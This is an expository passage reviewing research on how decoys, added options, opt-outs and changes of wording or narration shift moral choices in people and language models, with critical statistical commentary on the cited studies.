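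But a comparison can also make a trivial difference look decisive. A volunteer who sees that one patient would gain eight years and another nine may choose the second, even though doctors cannot forecast that precisely. Whoever picks the pair can also influence the answer, because eight years looks better next to five than next to twelve. Some moral questions are not comparative. Whether an indirect killing was right should not depend on which other killing is shown with it, yet its average rating in the poster's first study fell from 1.32 to 0.50 when a direct killing appeared beside it.

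Sunstein (2018) argues in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A* that experiments comparing single and side-by-side judgments cannot establish whether either kind is reliable. It makes sense to match the question to the decision being studied. Allocating one kidney between two patients already involves a comparison, so volunteers should see both patients. A juror deciding whether one defendant acted wrongly has less reason to look at another defendant's crime.

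It is harder to say whether to trust a choice between two particular patients or a general rule. Heydari, Meyer and Chabris (2025), in *Medical rationing choices of laypeople and clinicians are often illogical*, surveyed 2,007 laypeople and 1,256 clinicians during the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic. In both groups, participants' decisions about which patient to treat conflicted with rationing policies they endorsed. The specific cases may have brought out something the policies overlooked, or distracted people from policies they had good reasons to keep.

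Language models would suit a test of separate and joint evaluation because a model can rate each case in a fresh conversation. Wasson and colleagues always showed models two wrongs together, so their results don't show whether separate ratings would rank the wrongs in the same order. Huang compared ratings with free-text decisions, which varies the form of the answer rather than the number of cases shown at once.

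## Adding or changing a third option

Suppose a third patient, C, joins A and B on the kidney list. C has one child and would gain seven years from the transplant. A has a stronger claim than C on both counts (two children, eight years), while B (no children, twelve years) has a stronger claim only on years. C is therefore a decoy. Hardly anyone should choose C, and adding C gives no information about whether children matter more than years. If more volunteers pick A once C is on the list, that is an attraction effect, which violates independence of irrelevant alternatives.

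### The hurricane plans

Hao and Lewis looked for this effect in three experiments on moral choices. The first used rescue plans like the hurricane pair, where A has a 40% chance of saving 25 people and B has a 30% chance of saving 33. On average A saves 10 people and B saves 9.9, so even a small influence could change the choice. The decoy was worse than A in one version and worse than B in the other, and each participant's two answers fit one of these patterns.

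| Choice when the decoy is worse than A | Choice when the decoy is worse than B | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | Consistent |
| B | B | Consistent |
| A | B | Target reversal |
| B | A | Competitor reversal |
| Decoy chosen in either version | | Counted separately |

The scores below come from 51 students. Each score is the share of reversals that went towards the target (the plan that beats the decoy), so 0.5 means no effect. Another 150 students chose between bets with the same numbers, such as a 40% chance of $25.

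| Third option | Bets | Rescue plans |
|---|---|---|
| Worse than the target on one feature | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Worse than the target on both features | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| Worse than both main options (control) | 0.45 | 0.33 |

With rescue plans, target reversals outnumbered competitor reversals by about five to one for the first type of decoy and three to one for the second. The control option favours neither plan, so its score should be near 0.5. Its observed score of 0.33 is based on few reversals, and the plausible range, 0.18 to 0.58, includes 0.5. Decoys affected choices about lives at least as much as choices about money, although the two groups took part at different times and were not randomly assigned.

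How often people reversed is less clear. In the main text, target reversals occur in 10% to 15% of pairs and are rarest in the control condition, but in the appendix the control condition has the highest rate, at 16%. Either way, most people chose the same plan both times.

### Prisoners, laptops and boots

Some students may have treated the rescue plans as arithmetic problems, so the second experiment used nine varied scenarios. 475 American adults saw the two versions of each scenario a day apart. In one, a sheriff who has to release a prisoner from an overcrowded jail weighs the motive for the robbery against the risk of another robbery. In another, a shopper weighs the price of a laptop against how well the manufacturer treats its workers.

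Hao and Lewis dropped two scenarios, one because of an error and one because too many people chose the decoy. In the other seven, decoys that were worse on one feature produced target reversals in 22% of pairs and competitor reversals in 15%. The competitor reversals show roughly how often people changed their choices for reasons unrelated to the decoy, so the decoy accounts for only about seven percentage points. Decoys that were worse on both features produced each kind of reversal in 23% of pairs, which suggests they had no effect.

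The effects behind that even split went in opposite directions. Only five scenarios had decoys that were worse on both features. The score was 0.71 for the jail scenario but 0.28 for one about buying boots, where people moved away from the option that beat the decoy.

In the third experiment, 456 people saw both versions in a single session, with 16 unrelated pairs of questions mixed in. This experiment also used wider price gaps in the two shopping scenarios and different ages for the victims in one jail scenario. The table gives the scores for decoys that were worse on one feature.

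| Scenario | What the chooser weighs | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency medicine | Speed against pollution | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| Unavoidable car accident | Type of injury against its probability | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| Jail, first version | Motive against risk of reoffending | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Jail, second version | Motive against the victim's age | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Hurricane rescue | Lives against probability | 0.59 | 0.70 |
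| Laptop | Price against workers' treatment | 0.43 | 0.93 |
| Boots | Price against workers' treatment | 0.24 | 0.82 |

The result reversed in the shopping scenarios. Hao and Lewis suggest that the original prices were too close together, so people looked mainly at how the companies treated their workers. But a strong preference for one company would not by itself move the score from 0.5. Something not yet identified in the original materials must have favoured the competitor.

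Reversals were also much rarer in the third experiment. People chose consistently in 78% to 82% of pairs, with target reversals in about 10% and competitor reversals in about 5%. Memory is a likely reason. Participants spent 25 seconds on a scenario the first time and 17 seconds the second, so many may have repeated their first answer. The results of the second experiment fit this explanation, since the attraction effect appeared in the group's choices on the first day but not on the second.

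Some participants in the third experiment first read an explanation, with an example, of how one option can be plainly worse than another, and were told that some of the questions would contain such a pair. This warning made no difference to their reversals. That is only weak evidence that warnings cannot help, because this one did not tell people to ignore the worse option, and they had 48 questions to answer after reading it.

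### One person's decoy

People disagree more about motives for robbery than about whether saving 25 people is better than saving 22 at the same odds, which everyone accepts. In the second jail scenario, the prisoners are a man who robbed a middle-aged person to help a friend's sick pet, a man who robbed a child to help his own sick child, and a man who robbed a child to help his sick parent. Hao and Lewis intended the third prisoner as a decoy for the second, because most people in a preliminary survey thought a sick child a better excuse than a sick parent. For someone who thinks the opposite, the second prisoner is the decoy. If that person releases the third prisoner, the researchers will wrongly record the choice as irrational.

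Hao and Lewis's scenario about which of three hurricane survivors to rescue, given their ages and their chances, is probably an example of this. They dropped it because more than 40% of people chose the supposed decoy.

Hao and Lewis simulated 500 participants to see how far such disagreements could explain the differences between scenarios. Each simulated participant had the rankings of one of the 57 students in the preliminary survey, mostly chose consistently and sometimes made mistakes. The simulation matched the rates of decoy choices and target reversals fairly well, but produced too few consistent pairs and too many competitor reversals.

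This supports the idea that personal rankings matter, but it doesn't explain why decoys attract anyone. The rankings in the simulation also came from different people. A more direct check gave the idea less support. Participants in the experiments had answered questions about single features beforehand. When Hao and Lewis removed the cases where someone had not picked the expected best level, the overall results stayed the same.

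### Ethicists and job candidates

The philosopher Peter Unger argued in the 1990s that extra options could overturn people's usual verdict against pushing the man in the footbridge dilemma. *Intuitive Expertise and Irrelevant Options* tests his claim on lay people and moral philosophers, using a version with a runaway train. Overall, the added options raised the ratings for pushing. But someone can move from "very wrong" to "somewhat wrong" and still refuse to push, so higher ratings do not necessarily overturn the verdict.

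Horvath and Wiegmann (2021), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, later compared expert ethicists with lay people on five well-known biases. The ethicists did only slightly better, and some of the biases affected them too. Hao and Lewis cite this work as evidence that a third option can reverse choices in trolley-style cases regardless of the chooser's expertise. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's results on order and wording had already given little reason to expect training in ethics to prevent such effects.

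Third options can also affect how people judge one another. *Social Decoys* reports seven hiring experiments with 6,312 participants. One main candidate scored high on warmth and low on competence, and the other had the opposite profile. Some participants also saw a third candidate who was slightly worse than one of these two on both qualities. Everyone rated how likely they would be to hire each candidate, from 1 to 7. These are average ratings from two of the experiments, one with only male candidates and one with only female candidates.

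| Candidates shown | Warm candidate | Competent candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Two men | 5.24 | 5.78 |
| Two men, and a decoy worse than the warm one | 5.53 | 5.46 |
| Two women | 5.46 | 5.72 |
| Two women, and a decoy worse than the competent one | 5.16 | 5.98 |

A decoy for the warm man turned the competent man's clear lead into a near tie, and a decoy for the competent woman widened her lead, largely by lowering her rival's rating. A decoy for the competent man did not reliably raise his rating, and one for the warm woman barely changed hers. *Social Decoys* connects this pattern to stereotypes, because the decoys that worked favoured warm men and competent women, who do not fit the usual expectations.

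None of the individual changes in the table is statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, although the overall pattern in each experiment is. Each participant saw only one set of candidates, so the experiments cannot show how many people would have chosen differently with another set.

### Does the effect need numbers?

The candidates' warmth and competence appeared as rows of hearts and stars, which people could count. The experimenters chose this format because Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, doubt that decoys matter much unless features are presented as numbers. Frederick, Lee and Baskin ran 19 studies with options such as fruit, hotel rooms and soft drinks, in which people could see, taste or read about at least one feature without a number attached. Decoys did not reliably raise the target's share in any of these studies,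 and the share sometimes fell. For example, when people could also taste a watered-down grape drink, the share choosing the normal grape drink over cherry dropped from 53% to 39%, though the drop fell just short of statistical significance.

Frederick and colleagues then changed only how the chances were shown. People chose between a 73% chance of winning $197 and a 28% chance of winning $516, with or without a decoy that was worse than the second gamble. When the chances appeared as percentages, the decoy doubled the share of people who chose the second gamble, from 14% to 28%. When they appeared as the shaded part of a wheel, the share rose only from 24% to 26%. A second study with different gambles found a rise from 21% to 37% with percentages and from 34% to 35% with wheels. In both studies, the two formats gave similar results with the decoy and differed mostly without it, when more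 people chose the riskier gamble if they saw wheels.

Hao and Lewis found a strong effect in an emergency medicine scenario that described pollution as "low", "medium" or "high", which doesn't fit a simple rule that every feature must have a number. But these words form an obvious scale, so a reader can spot the worse option as easily as with numbers. The one scenario without any figures, which set motive against the victim's age, gave weak and uncertain results in both experiments. The missing numbers may not explain this, because the effect was no stronger in the third experiment for the jail scenario that did include percentages.

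The dispute affects how widely the findings apply. A committee that allocates kidneys from a spreadsheet is in much the same position as Hao and Lewis's participants. A doctor who has met the patients and their families is more like someone tasting the drinks, and the evidence that decoys affect choices in that situation is poor.

### Third options worth choosing

Patient C is a decoy because anyone who would consider C should prefer A. Suppose the hospital instead offers to give this kidney to A and put B first in line for the next one. Many people could reasonably prefer that to both original options, and they would not be inconsistent if they switched to it from A or B.

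Adding a real option can also change how people see the other two. In one version of the trolley problem, the bystander can also stop the trolley by jumping in front of it. According to a 2013 study by Ezio Di Nucci, this option makes people much less willing to divert the trolley onto another person. A plausible reason is that they ask whether they may impose a sacrifice they would not make themselves. If so, the new option gives them a moral reason not to divert the trolley, which a slightly worse rescue plan cannot.

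In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) added two real options to each of 307 dilemmas. One was a compromise that used a definite rule to keep an important aim from each side. The other was a reframed option that brought in a new principle, a person the story had left out or a different time scale. In the kidney case, a reframed option might be to test both patients' relatives as living donors. People wrote the added options for 164 dilemmas, and OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote them for the other 143. Five people and 15 language models then judged every dilemma.

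People and models both often chose the new options, and compromises were usually the most popular choice. (Choi and colleagues also cite a wartime experiment in which 71% of people chose an intermediate option at least once.) But the models' choices depended heavily on who had written the new options.

| Share choosing either new option | Written by people | Written by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 62% |
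| GPT-5 | 45% | 90% |
| Average of all 15 models | 41% | 82% |

Most of the other models showed a similar gap, so GPT-5 recognising its own work cannot be the whole explanation. The models may prefer a writing style they share, and GPT-5 may also have written better options. Judges in a separate comparison preferred its compromises to the human ones. But if its options were better, the people who answered the dilemmas should have favoured them too, and they chose them only slightly more often. The two sets of options also belonged to different dilemmas, so differences between the stories may explain part of the gap.

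With neutral instructions, all 12 models in this check chose the new options less often. The share for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 66% to 53%. The main prompt had told the models to consider whether each option was ethical, feasible and helpful in resolving the conflict, and the last criterion may have encouraged them to compromise.

Choi and colleagues report that models agree with people more when people pick a new option than when they pick an original one. On average, models also chose a new option in about 67% of the dilemmas where people did, and an original option in 50% of the dilemmas where people chose an original one. But the models chose new options about 60% of the time overall, so answers unrelated to people's would still match in about 60% of the first group and 40% of the second. Relative to that baseline, agreement is slightly better when people pick an original option.

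These figures also cannot establish that anyone violated independence. A compromise closer to A will draw more of A's supporters than B's, which changes the ratio of A to B choices even if nobody's preference between A and B changes. Different people answered the two-option and four-option versions, so no one's choices can be compared across the two.

### Declining to decide

A third option can also let people avoid the choice. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026), people and nine language models chose between patients who differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependants, and could flip a coin instead. People used the coin in most of the scenarios, but the models rarely did. Even Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model that used it most, used it much less than people. Relabelling the option as "both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" changed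 how often some models picked it, but models still rarely declined to choose.

Those results seem to conflict with the study by Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce on patients who had damaged their own health, in which most models chose "decide randomly" in nearly every run. The two experiments used different models and stories. A model may have learned that doctors should not punish patients for smoking, and so choose a lottery when smoking is the main difference between them, but have learned no similar rule against favoring a patient who is 30 years younger. Whatever the cause, a model's willingness to leave a decision to chance depends on the case, so one experiment cannot show that models in general are decisive.

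Dickerson and colleagues also tried to teach four small open models when to flip a coin. They trained the models on 30 kidney decisions from each of 132 people and tested them on ten more from each. The models began to choose the coin flip and predicted people's decisions better. But more than 60% of their coin flips were in cases the person had decided, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped.

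Forced choices can also distort what researchers infer about people. Gawronski's method of using four versions of each dilemma has a statistical model behind it. With probability $C$, a person answers according to the consequences. Otherwise, with probability $N$, the person follows the norm. That leaves a share of answers

$$(1-C)(1-N)$$

in which neither consideration settles the matter and the person acts, or does nothing, out of habit. Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer (2026), in *Norm conflicts and morality*, build on a version of this model that lets people skip the dilemma when they are unsure.

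Suppose a sacrifice would save more lives but break a norm, and let $C$ be 0.3 and $N$ be 0.5. Then 30% of respondents favour the sacrifice because of its consequences, 35% oppose it because of the norm, and 35% are unsure. If the unsure respondents have to answer and choose inaction 80% of the time, the result will be 37% for the sacrifice and 63% against. If they all skip instead, it will be 30% for, 35% against and 35% skipped. The large majority against the sacrifice becomes a narrow lead, though nobody's view has changed. This change in the ratio of the two answers breaks Luce's constant ratio rule, but it isn't irrational.

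Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer compared the two formats and found evidence in favour of letting people opt out. The extra answer also lets researchers test the original model's assumption that a norm has the same force when it forbids an act as when it requires someone to prevent one. In Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer's earlier work, the force differed between the two cases.

### A model that reads the whole list

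Language models usually see all the options in a single prompt, so an added option could affect how they assess the others. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) measured this with Jev, a commercial model that receives a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. Jev sorted bank customers' questions, other requests and news stories into categories, tasks unrelated to morality. The researchers tracked the odds between the correct category and its strongest rival.

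Every type of added option shifted those odds by more than random variation could explain. In the two main sets of tasks, even adding an irrelevant news topic that received at most 0.1% of the probability typically changed the odds by a factor of about 1.2. A change of that size would move a 70% probability to about 66% or 74%. In the banking questions, adding one option changed Jev's top answer in 5% to 6% of cases, compared with 1% when nothing was changed. Adding a reworded version of the rival category as a separate option changed the top answer in 15% of cases.

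That last test resembles the kidney list with a second parent on it, where Luce's rule gives the wrong prediction. The rule predicts that adding the reworded rival would lower the correct category's average probability from 66% to 49%. The probability fell only to 64%, because the new option took its share mostly from the rival it duplicated. An option that merely resembled the rival also took probability from it, which is the opposite of an attraction effect.

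These similar options were not decoys in Hao and Lewis's sense, because one wrong category is not a worse version of another. Rajput and colleagues leave such decoys for future work. They also ran a small ordinary language model on the same tasks and read the probabilities it gave to each option's name. Adding one option typically changed this model's odds by a factor of two to three, much more than it changed Jev's. Researchers who infer moral preferences from a model's probabilities therefore have reason to keep the list of options fixed.

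Asking Jev a separate yes-or-no question about each option almost eliminated the problem, but the highest-scoring option was then correct 8.7 percentage points less often. Moral dilemmas have no agreed answer against which to measure such a loss.

Choi and colleagues gave models real alternatives, Dickerson and colleagues gave them a way to avoid choosing, and Rajput and colleagues gave them irrelevant categories. None of them tested a plainly worse decoy in a moral choice, so their results don't show whether models have the attraction effect that Hao and Lewis found in people. A researcher could test this by giving a model the same hurricane plans, shuffling the order of the options, and repeating each version often enough to measure the noise floor.

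## Changing the story around the dilemma in tests of language models

A variant of the kidney dilemma can change the story while keeping the patients' medical facts the same. The hospital might be in another city, the surgeon might narrate, or patient A might be the volunteer's sister. Researchers who test language models produce such variants in bulk, usually by having another model rewrite the original. They give the model under test both versions, count how often its answer changes, and compare that flip rate with the noise floor.

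The city in the story should not affect who gets the kidney. Thoughtful people disagree about whether it should matter that a patient is the decision-maker's sister, so a model that changes its answer for her may not be inconsistent.

### Small edits and the noise floor

For the Reddit experiment in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B at a temperature of 0.4. The models had to give one of five verdicts: the narrator was at fault, the other person was, both were, nobody was, or more information was needed. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the variants. Its smallest edits removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant one, such as "The weather that day was unusually warm for the season."

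These edits flipped 7.5% of verdicts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat this effect as noise because it is within the noise floor of 4% to 13%.

That comparison needs a correction, because the two figures measure different things. The noise floor here is the share of dilemmas on which three runs of the original did not all agree. The flip rate compares one answer to the edited version with the most common of those three answers. Suppose a model gives one verdict with probability $q$ and a second verdict otherwise. Three runs then disagree with probability $3q(1-q)$, but a fourth run differs from the majority of the first three with probability

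$$q(1-q)\,[1 + 4q(1-q)].$$

At $q = 0.95$ these are 14% and 6%. When there are only two verdicts, the comparable floor is always between one third and two thirds of the published one.

| Model | Three runs disagree | Comparable floor | Flips after small edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 1.3–2.6% | 7.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 2.1–4.1% | 7.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8% | 3.3–6.5% | 7.6% |
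| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 4.5–8.9% | 8.2% |

So small edits probably changed a few verdicts for every model except DeepSeek, whose flips could all be noise. GPT-4.1's flip rate exceeds even its uncorrected noise floor.

Some of the edits may not have been trivial, however. In a post about body image, Gemini removed the sentence that gave the narrator's age, height and weight, and at least three of the four models changed their verdict. A careful human judge might also have considered those details relevant. Two people who checked 100 variants of all kinds agreed that every one kept the central conflict, but one noticed unintended changes in 19 and the other in 8.

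### Shifts and flips

Comparing single answers gives little information about how far a model's leaning has moved. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) collected 60 answers to each version of a dilemma at a temperature of 1. They used three wordings of the question and both orders of the options, with ten repeats of each combination, so that effects of wording and order would largely average out.

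Their dilemmas come from MoralChoice, a set that Nino Scherrer and colleagues published in 2023. Each of its 680 ambiguous dilemmas offers two actions and tests a rule such as "do not kill" or "do not deceive". In one, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. Sauter and Schirmer used 302 dilemmas in which exactly one action breaks the rule and at least one of their variants made sense.

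Let $p(x)$ be the probability that a model breaks the rule in the original dilemma $x$, and $p(x')$ the probability in the variant $x'$. Sauter and Schirmer define three measures.

- The preference shift is $p(x') - p(x)$.
- The flip rate is the share of dilemmas in which the more probable action changes, which happens when $p$ crosses 50%.
- The boundary mass is the share of dilemmas in which $p(x)$ is within a chosen distance of 50%, such as ten percentage points.

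Two invented cases show that a large shift in a model's answers may not flip its majority answer, while a small shift may. In the first, a model chooses to kill the gang's leader in 5% of its answers when the hostages are strangers and in 45% when they are family, so its majority answer stays the same despite a shift of 40 percentage points. In the second, it chooses to break a promise in 48% of its answers to the original dilemma and 52% of its answers to the variant, a shift of 4 points that flips its majority answer.

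| | Hostages | Promise |
|---|---|---|
| Preference shift | +40 points | +4 points |
| Does the preferred action flip? | No | Yes |
| Chance that one answer to each version differs | 46% | 50% |
| Chance that two answers to the original differ | 10% | 50% |

Only the promise case counts as a flip, though the model's leaning in it has barely moved. With 60 answers to each version, the difference between two shares near 50% has a standard error of about nine percentage points, so asking the same question again could easily produce that flip. When boundary mass is high, many of a model's flips may be due to chance.

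### Unrelated stories

Some psychology experiments suggest that people are more helpful when they smell cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar effect in language models in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* They put a short, unrelated story before each MoralChoice dilemma and joined the two with the word "Later". Ten of the stories were pleasant, ten neutral and ten unpleasant, with subjects such as a picnic, getting ready for work or a foul smell. The researchers left out extreme events such as a death in the family, because grief could excuse someone from their usual duties.

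The tests covered GPT-4.1 and three small open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, and measured the probabilities of the answers directly. On ambiguous dilemmas, the stories changed the probability of an action by an average of 10 to 21 percentage points, counting changes in either direction.

MoralChoice also has 687 easy dilemmas, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. On these, unpleasant stories lowered Llama's probability of choosing the right action by an average of 30 points. Compared with neutral stories, though, they lowered it by no more than about 9 points in any model. At least 20 of Llama's 30 points must therefore have come from adding a story, whatever its tone.

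The unpleasantness of the story mattered more when models judged other people's everyday behaviour. Gemma's probability of answering "It's wrong" was 48 percentage points higher with an unpleasant story in its instructions than with no story, and 53 points higher than with a neutral story. On 250 Reddit posts, the stories also shifted the verdicts, but the direction varied between models.

The effects were consistently smaller for GPT-4.1, so these figures may not generalize to larger models. Telling models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably reduce the effects, and it increased them for some models.

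Shaw and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully rule out that the stories are morally relevant. MoralChoice addresses the reader as "you", so a story about your unpleasant morning can look like information about the main character of the dilemma. In one case, Qwen3 wrote in its reasoning that trouble with a messy roommate might have put the user in a bad mood and influenced the decision. Considering the user's mood would be reasonable when predicting what they will do, but the test is about what they should do.

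### Who tells the story

In the Reddit experiment, Gemini changed the narration of each post in two ways. Together, these rewrites flipped 24.3% of verdicts, about three times as many as the small edits did. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that models treat the narrator's viewpoint as morally significant.

The breakdown gives less support to that conclusion. Third-person rewrites flipped 27.3% of verdicts and first-person rewrites flipped 21.3%. The original posts were already in the first person, so the first-person rewrites must have changed verdicts through something other than viewpoint. They removed the forum's slang and ended with a question such as "Am I at fault?", and the models then chose from plain labels such as "At_Fault" instead of the forum's "You're the Asshole". The third-person rewrites made similar changes and also changed the narrator, but their flip rate was only six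 percentage points higher. Comparing the two rewrites directly, with matching labels, would better estimate the effect of viewpoint.

The new labels may also have changed the moral question. A person can be at fault over something minor without being an "asshole", even though the original instructions defined that label in terms of fault. Changing the viewpoint can also affect judgments, because a reader may reasonably discount parts of a first-person account of a quarrel, whereas a neutral narrator presents the same events as fact.

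Gemini also added short remarks intended to sway the verdict, and these flipped 10.8% of verdicts. Some of the remarks were evidence, such as a narrator's admission that "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way", which reveals a habit and is a good reason to judge them more harshly.

Other remarks added no facts about what happened. In one post, a man questions his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which tends to make her anxious, and ends by asking if he was wrong to question it. When Gemini replaced that ending with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four models went from blaming nobody to blaming him. Across all the posts, self-justification raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 percentage points. Even this change may be reasonable, because the edits could remove signs of doubt or remorse. For example, Gemini deleted "I felt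 bad for blowing up" from another post.

### The same story in another format

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also changed how the models had to answer, using 1,200 of the original and edited posts. In one format the models gave a verdict and then an explanation, in another they explained first, and in a third they received the instructions in a system message, a separate field that developers use for standing instructions. Verdicts agreed across these formats only 67.6% of the time, though a breakdown by model gives averages of 71% to 78%. GPT-4.1 gave the most consistent verdicts when the same prompt was repeated, but it changed 39% of its verdicts on unedited posts when the instructions moved to the system message, compared with 11% for Claude.

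These changes give a model no moral reason to answer differently, so they are a cleaner test of stability than the rewritten narration. They can also make an effect of the format look like a moral view, as the bias towards "no" in yes/no questions does.

The samples do not support Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's further conclusion that format matters more than any change to the story. The 1,200 posts were split equally among four verdicts, whereas in the full collection more than half of the verdicts blamed the other person, and those were the most stable. The smaller sample therefore contained a higher proportion of close calls, which would raise both the flip rate and the noise floor.

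When the models received a post with no instructions, as they might from an ordinary user, they often gave advice without blaming anyone. The share of replies that blamed the narrator fell from 38% to 9%. The exact figures are uncertain because another model sorted these replies into the five verdicts, and it matched human raters only about half the time.

### An argument inside the question

Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, kept the story fixed and varied the argument in the question that followed it. They wrote four stories and, for each story, three questions in the style of deontology, three in the style of utilitarianism and three in the style of virtue ethics, which judges acts by the character they express. They gave the resulting 36 prompts to three fairly small open models, GPT-OSS-20B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

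Gemini and human annotators then translated the replies into modal logic, a formal notation for what is necessary, possible, obligatory or permitted. The researchers looked for contradictions between replies to questions in the same style. The highest contradiction rate they report, 78%, represents seven of the nine pairs of replies for one story and one theory. Across the whole experiment, 19 of 108 pairs (about 18%) contradicted each other.

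The story behind the 78% concerns a woman with dementia who asks every morning where her husband is, although he died five years ago. Her child tells her that he is at the grocery store. One question presents this lie as a violation of the universal duty to tell the truth. Another presents telling her the truth as putting a rigid rule ahead of the duty to protect a vulnerable person. Both end with "Is this morally correct?", but "this" refers to lying in the first question and to telling the truth in the second.

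Llama replied that the answer to the first question depended on motivations and consequences, and that the answer to the second depended on weighing honesty against unnecessary harm. Nokhiz and colleagues count these replies as inconsistent because one describes a state of affairs and the other an obligation. Most readers would probably see both replies as the same undecided view.

In other cases, the question changed facts that the theory treats as decisive. One story is about dividing a library budget between busy branches and small ones. In one utilitarian question, funding the small branches would do more good overall because their users have no alternative. In another, an even split would overwhelm the busy branches and reduce total library use. A consistent utilitarian could recommend different budgets in the two cases.

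The prompts also hinted at a theory without telling the model to adopt it, so a model that departed from the theory had not broken a commitment. Nobody ran the same prompt twice, so it is unknown how often answers to an identical prompt would contradict each other. That rate would include any contradictions caused by mistakes in the translation into logic. The experiment is a useful pilot for testing consistency within one theory, but it does not establish how inconsistent these models are.

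### Higher stakes, suffering and family

Sauter and Schirmer chose changes known to affect human judgment. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote up to three variants of each MoralChoice dilemma. In the hostage case, one variant adds that killing the leader could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes by the gang. Another describes the hostages' terrified screams, and a third makes the hostages "your family".

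The researchers tested 22 models from six families of developers, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 3.1 70B. In the original dilemmas, 19 of the 22 usually kept the rule. All three kinds of context made nearly every model more willing to break it, mostly by 5 to 15 points. The table gives the average shift towards breaking the rule for two of the models and for people in a smaller survey.

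| | Benefits spelled out | Suffering described | Family or friends affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 5.3 points | 3.7 points | 4.7 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.5 points | 6.8 points | 6.1 points |
| 132 people, 20 dilemmas | 8.3 points | 10.5 points | 12.2 points |

Most models reacted most strongly to the benefits, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 reacted more to suffering and personal ties. Newer versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models tended to shift less than older ones, while newer Llama and DeepSeek models shifted more. None of these four studies tested a model newer than late 2025, so the size of the effects in current models is unknown.

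The researchers acknowledge that they had no control in which GPT-4o added something irrelevant. Most models initially broke the rule much less than half the time, so anything that made their answers more random would have moved them towards 50% and looked like a new willingness to break rules. The differences between models suggest that randomness is not the whole explanation. Based on the lines the researchers fitted across the 22 models, a model that already broke the rule half the time would still shift by about 5 to 10 points, while randomness alone would not shift it.

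DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 were near a 50/50 split on few of the original dilemmas, but they often reversed their preferred action when the benefits or the suffering became explicit. Noise around an even split cannot easily explain these reversals.

Each of the three changes could matter morally. Preventing further crimes is an additional benefit, although GPT-4o was told to leave the main outcomes alone. Many people believe they owe more to their family than to strangers. A daughter deciding whether to smuggle medicine for her father may reasonably consider their relationship, but a doctor allocating kidneys should not consider family ties. The ideal shift in choices therefore depends on the chooser's role and is not always zero. Sauter and Schirmer found that they could raise or lower the shift in Llama 3.1 8B by adjusting the model's internal activity, so developers have to decide how much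 sensitivity is right.

People in the survey reacted most to personal ties and least to spelled-out benefits, while the average model showed the reverse order. This difference is tentative because the margins of error for the three human figures overlap heavily. The participants were also mostly young Europeans and were told to go with their first intuition.

Sauter and Schirmer also checked whether the same dilemmas moved people and models most. For GPT-5.1 the correlations were close to zero, and a model that agreed with people on the original dilemmas did not necessarily shift on the same dilemmas as they did. But the survey was too small to settle this. Only about 33 people saw each version of a dilemma, so the human shift on any one dilemma has a standard error of around 12 points, as large as the average shift. With that much noise, even a model that reacted exactly as people do would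 have shown a weak correlation.

People and models differed more clearly in dilemmas that contain an explicit command, such as a military order to stand down while civilians are in danger. In these cases, added context changed people's answers a lot but hardly changed the models' answers. Sauter and Schirmer suspect that training models to follow instructions makes them treat the order in the story as binding.

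## Testing whether many choices fit one ranking

A flip rate compares answers two at a time. Researchers can also collect twenty or more answers from one person or model and check whether a single ranking explains them all. Most people do well on these tests. Language models' results are mixed and depend heavily on how strict the test is and whether the researcher averages the answers first.

### A war with compromises

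An ordinary trolley dilemma has only two answers, both extreme, so it is little use for testing GARP. In *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022) wrote a wartime dilemma that also allows compromises. Country A is certain to defeat country B. A can keep fighting with conventional weapons, which kills drafted soldiers on both sides, or bomb B's civilians, which ends the war sooner. Participants choose the combination of soldier and civilian deaths that feels morally right to them.

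Let $S$ be the number of soldiers at risk and $r$ the number of soldiers saved for each civilian sacrificed. If A spares $c$ civilians, the number of soldiers saved is

$$s = S - r\,c.$$

So $r$ is the number of soldiers who die for each civilian spared. The researchers varied $S$ and $r$ to make 21 menus with two to seven options each. Every menu included both extremes, and six menus included only those two options.

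Two of the real menus show how someone can contradict themselves. Each pair of numbers gives civilians spared and soldiers saved, in millions.

| Soldiers at risk | Soldiers saved per civilian | Options | Suppose the person picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 3.5 | (2, 0), (1, 3), (0, 7) | (1, 3) |
| 6 million | 2 | (3, 0), (2, 2), (1, 4), (0, 6) | (0, 6) |

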